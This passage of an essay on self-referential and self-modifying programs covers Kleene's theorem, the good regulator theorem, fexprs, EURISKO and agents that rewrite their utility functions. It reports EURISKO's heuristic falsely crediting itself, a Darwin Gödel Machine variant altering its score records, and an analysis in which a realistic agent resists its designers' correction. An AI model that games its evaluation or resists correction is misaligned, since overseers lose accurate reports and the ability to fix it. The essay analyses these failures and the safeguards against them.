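That argument combines three computable steps into a function g, which takes a program's text, simulates it for a limited time, evaluates the run and returns a modified text. The aim is a program ω that outputs g(ω), its own modified text. The preprint instead applies the version of Kleene's theorem due to Rogers, which gives

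φ_ω = φ_g(ω).

This equation means that ω behaves exactly like its modified version. If g adds a line that increases a program's output by 1, the equation can hold only for a program that produces no number, for example because it runs forever. The mistake is easy to repair with Kleene's own version. Setting f(e, x) = g(e) gives a program e that outputs g(e) on every input, as required.

The main theorem has a more serious problem. It states that any such self-improving program can reach every possible program text through a series of modifications. But under the preprint's definitions, each program's stored instructions determine its successor. A program whose modification step returns the text unchanged meets the definition and never becomes anything else. The proof does not account for this because it uses different modification steps as needed. It enumerates all possible texts until the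 desired one is in storage, then switches to a step that outputs that text. Every text is reachable if someone outside the program may choose the steps, but this is blind enumeration, unrelated to improvement.

A second theorem is meant to show that the introspective design is necessary. It assumes that the system can make any specified edit to itself and that nobody supplies any part of its code from outside. Such a system must carry a description of itself, as a quine does. The theorem doesn't apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the outer program gives each agent the location of its code. Zhang and colleagues regard systems with such outside help as not fully autonomous. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't show that these systems will stop improving. Also, a computer program can usually read its own source file.

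A program can contain an exact copy of its own weights. A computer stores each weight as a finite string of digits and can copy all of them without error, so Kleene's theorem applies to a program that includes its weights as much as to any other. This contradicts the preprint's further claim that a model's knowledge of its weights could only be approximate, because weights are numerical and small errors would build up over repeated self-modification. Even with the program's complete text, working out what its 70 billion weights do would take further analysis.

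## Whether self-models help or hinder control

Even a complete copy of its own weights would give a language model little it could act on, so a system can have a self-model without benefiting from it. Royer's proof that branching cannot produce self-reference does not show that a system needs self-reference to steer itself, and Doyle found constant self-inspection too slow to be practical. The best-known argument that controllers need models comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and animals.

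### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator whose actions combine with events in the rest of the system to produce an outcome. They counted regulation as successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become more varied.

Suppose cold, mild and warm days are equally common, and a heater keeps a room at 20 degrees when set to high on cold days, low on mild days and off on warm days. If a thermostat always picks the right setting, the entropy of the room's temperature is 0. If it instead picks high or low with equal probability on cold days, and low leaves the room at 15 degrees, then the room is at 15 degrees one day in six. The entropy is then about 0.65 bits.

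The theorem states that, among regulators that keep the entropy of outcomes as low as possible, the simplest always responds to the same event with the same action. If a regulator sometimes produces different outcomes from the same event, it could lower the entropy by shifting probability towards one of them. If several actions produce the same outcome from an event, keeping only one of them makes the regulator simpler.

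Conant and Ashby called such a rule a model of the system. That fits the heater, because anyone who sees the setting can infer the weather. But if a cellar stays at 12 degrees in all weather with the heater off, the simplest optimal regulator never turns the heater on. This regulator satisfies the theorem, but nobody could infer the weather from its actions, so it isn't a model of the weather in Minsky's sense. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection, that the "model" may assign the same action to every event. The theorem also doesn't require the outcome to be desirable, since holding the room at 5 degrees all year would give an entropy of 0 too.

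The good regulator theorem concerns events outside the regulator, so it supports a self-model only where part of the regulator is also part of what it has to regulate. One example is a laptop that slows its processor to avoid overheating. Its own computations produce the heat, so the best speed may depend on how busy the processor is. Even then, a fixed link from a load gauge to a speed setting may be enough, without any description of the laptop's programs.

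Conant and Ashby also compared correcting errors with preventing them, which gives a better reason for having a self-model. A cow's brain has a reflex that produces more heat after the blood has cooled, but in an icy wind, nerves in the skin usually trigger the response before the blood cools. A regulator that waits for an error can never remove all variation, because the error has to happen first. Similarly, a solver that can work out from its own text that a step will exhaust its memory can avoid that step instead of having to recover from the failure. However, this is an argument for prediction, which the theorem does not require.

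### World models in general agents

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. Anyone who can observe what a competent agent chooses for different goals can use those choices to calculate how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, where these probabilities are fixed, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent can see the current state. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

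Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter tells the robot to push the door ten times and gives it a goal with two alternatives: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot must commit to one alternative with its first action. The chance of at most six openings is 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. A perfect agent picks the more likely alternative, so as the experimenter raises r, it switches to "at most r" when r reaches 7. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens on roughly seven pushes in ten, although the robot never stated a probability.

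If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When p is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and about 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore have more accurate information about its environment.

An agent concerned only with the next state is an exception. Richens and colleagues constructed one that always makes the best choice, whatever the probabilities are, so its choices give no information about them. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the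 theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments the agent can only partly observe. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

The theorem applies to self-models only to a limited extent. If the states of the environment include the robot's battery level, a robot that succeeds at long goals involving the battery must have information about how each action drains it, which is knowledge about part of itself. But the probabilities describe what follows from each action, not which action the robot will choose or how its program chooses it. The theorem also proves only that the information is present in the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that it does not show that the agent uses the information, for example to plan. A model that an experimenter can recover from those choices is therefore not enough for a self-model, which has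 to be a model for the system itself.

### Wand's theorem and Shutt's reply

A self-model requires access to the system's own code or state, and this access can make the system harder for people to control. Programmers often replace a piece of code with equivalent code, such as `(+ x x)` with `(* 2 x)`, and compilers make thousands of such replacements automatically. These replacements are safe only if the rest of the program cannot detect them.

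A fexpr is a procedure that receives the text of its inputs instead of their values, so a program that contains one may behave differently after someone replaces `(+ 1 2)` with `3`. Reflective procedures in 3-Lisp are fexprs that also receive the environment and continuation.

Mitchell Wand proved in 1998 that this problem affects every expression in a language with fexprs. He called two expressions equivalent if swapping them makes no difference in any surrounding program. In his small language, a fexpr receives its input as a data structure that encodes the input's text. If two expressions differ anywhere, so do their encodings, and one can write a fexpr that checks that point and returns a different answer for each. Two expressions are therefore equivalent only if they are written identically, apart from renamed variables, as in `(lambda (x) x)` and `(lambda (y) y)`.

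The theorem is about whether a replacement is safe in every surrounding program, so a replacement may still be safe in a particular one. For example, `(+ 1 2)` and `3` are interchangeable wherever no fexpr can receive them. But someone has to establish this for each replacement, which can be difficult. In `(f (+ 1 2))`, what `f` refers to may depend on earlier steps of the run, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can determine in every case whether it will be a fexpr.

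John Shutt, who designed a Lisp dialect called Kernel around fexprs, accepted Wand's proof but argued that it depends on how one represents evaluation. In Wand's language, an expression runs unless something marks it as text. `(+ 1 2)` therefore stands for both a text and a computation, and anything that can tell the texts apart can tell the computations apart. Shutt made the opposite choice, so that an expression is only text unless an explicit marker causes it to run. If e is an environment in which + means addition, he would write the two computations as

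[eval (+ 1 2) e] and [eval 3 e].

The expressions `(+ 1 2)` and `3` both produce 3, and no surrounding program can inspect either one before it runs, so they are equivalent. Their texts are still different, as they should be. Shutt's system also keeps the usual laws for simplifying function calls.

Shutt agreed that two different source texts are never interchangeable in every program, because a fexpr might inspect the text itself. But his analysis separates this inspection from ordinary evaluation. An ordinary function in Kernel is a fexpr in a wrapper that evaluates the inputs first, so the function receives only values. A programmer who knows that a call reaches such a function can replace its inputs with equivalent ones, as in any other language. Fexprs therefore cause difficulties mainly when programmers cannot tell in advance what kind of procedure a call will reach.

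### EURISKO's credit-claiming heuristic

Wand's theorem assumes only that programs can read code. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s and early 1980s, could also change its own code. It stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb, in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could create or modify another. Each heuristic had a numerical rating that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery.

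One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible rating, and at first Lenat could not see why. He found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. It did no useful work. EURISKO tried many heuristics and favoured those with high ratings, so one that happened to edit the records in its own favour was bound to do well, even without a plan to deceive anyone.

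EURISKO's heuristics could change any of the program's code, so an ordinary safeguard would have been unreliable. Lenat eventually put a small part of the program into protected code that the rest could not modify.

EURISKO created another heuristic that classed all machine-created heuristics as bad and directed EURISKO to delete them. This heuristic also applied to itself, and EURISKO happened to delete it early on, which ended the purge.

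These incidents come from Lenat's own account and do not show how common such failures are. But about forty years later, a very different system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, produced a variant that also raised its score by altering the records the score was based on. In both cases the system could modify something its designers relied on to judge it.

### When an agent rewrites its goals

An agent might change what counts as success, rather than the record of its success as EURISKO's heuristic did. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) investigates when an ideal agent would do this. Its example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. The agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

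Suppose each move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A constant reward of 1 for ever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. The agent currently averages 0.5 per move, which is worth 5. If it rewrites its utility function, every later move will seem perfect to it, so it will play carelessly and average only 0.1 by the original standard. That is worth 1. Its decision depends on how it evaluates the future:

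| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later moves to come from | Value of not rewriting | Value of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present program | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present program | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the rewritten program | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent does not take into account that changing its goal will affect its play, so it is indifferent to the change and may make it by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues proved in general that a realistic agent makes only changes that are harmless by its original utility function. Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not change its utility function if it judges changes by that function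 and modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The later theorem also allows changes that the agent considers equally good.

The realistic agent is safer than the ignorant one because its better self-model correctly predicts how the rewritten program would play. But the same prediction gives it a reason to resist correction. Suppose the designers decide that the agent should let beginners win sometimes, and that the new program would average 0.2 by the old standard. The agent values this change at 2 and no change at 5, so it would prevent the correction if it could. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that such an agent might also stop exploring or learning if it expected either to lower its present utility.

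Their theorem does not rule out every kind of cheating. A realistic agent could still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins, because this changes the agent's input and leaves its utility function intact. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. A real agent would have to work this out, and if it relied on proofs it would face the Löbian obstacle.

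### Designs that grant less access

One restriction lets a program read its own code but not change it. A heuristic with read-only access could not have added its name to EURISKO's records. But Wand's problem remains, because telling two texts apart requires only reading. Reading can also help an agent cheat if it can write to something else, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could write to their test records.

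A program can also receive a copy of its state instead of the live state, as Sleight allows. Edits to the copy, whether mistaken or useful, do not affect the run. If the countdown program has a copy from when n was 600,000, it can infer that the loop will end at 0, but setting n to 0 in the copy does not shorten the run. Someone has to apply the change to the live program, so an operator has a chance to refuse it.

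In 2004, Gilad Bracha and David Ungar described a more flexible arrangement for object-oriented languages, whose programs consist of objects that combine data with procedures for working on it. In Java, every object has a built-in procedure that returns its class, which gives access to a list of the object's procedures. Any code that can use an object can therefore start to inspect it. Bracha and Ungar moved such facilities into separate objects called mirrors. Code needs a mirror to inspect an object, and a separate part of the system supplies the mirrors.

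Mirrors make reflective access a permission that designers can grant or withhold. Designers can give mirrors only to a debugger, make them read-only, or leave them out of the finished product. In a version of EURISKO with mirrors, only the component that assigned credit would need one that could change the list of discoverers. Programmers would also know which parts of a program could inspect its code, so they would have less to check before replacing part of that code.

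Such permissions work only if the program has no other way to reach its code. A program that can open files may be able to read its source without a mirror, and Everitt and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code. Since they expect highly intelligent agents to find ways like these, they prefer agents that do not want to modify themselves. But their realistic agent would also oppose changes by its designers, so the designers still need permissions that prevent it from blocking those changes.

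### The argument that safety requires reflection

Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, argue that a system which changes its own plans needs reflective reasoning to stay safe. (Steunebrink also wrote Sleight.) They want someone to be able to tell a factory system to switch immediately from assembling one product to another, while avoiding certain defects. Nobody can check all of the system's plans beforehand, because it makes new ones as it works. So it must be able to determine whether a new plan still meets its safety conditions, such as staying out of a forbidden area of the factory floor.

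Holon's design relies on compositional reasoning, which derives the properties of a whole plan from those of its parts. If two movements each stay out of the forbidden area, then so does the sequence of both. The self-model covers the system's own limits, such as its memory, battery life and lifting capacity, which can matter for safety as much as the layout of the floor. Suppose two jobs each use 60 per cent of a robot's battery. Either job is safe on a full charge, but a robot that attempts both without recharging will stop partway through the second, possibly in front of a moving vehicle. A checker that had a perfect map of the factory but no information about the battery would approve the plan.

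Holon is also meant to accept new orders at any time, unlike the realistic chess agent. Whether it does depends, in Everitt and colleagues' terms, on what its utility function rewards. An agent that values finishing its present order has a reason to avoid new ones. If it instead values carrying out the latest order, it has no such reason, but it may benefit from influencing people to give it easy orders.

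Steunebrink and colleagues argue for their design but report no test of whether it makes a system safer. They do show that something has to compare each new plan with the system's actual limits. A separate checker, which the planner could not change, could read the plan and the battery level and reject anything unsafe. The operator would then have to trust the checker and its model of the system, but not the planner. Lenat's protected code and the gate in Amin's reflective tower divide the work similarly.
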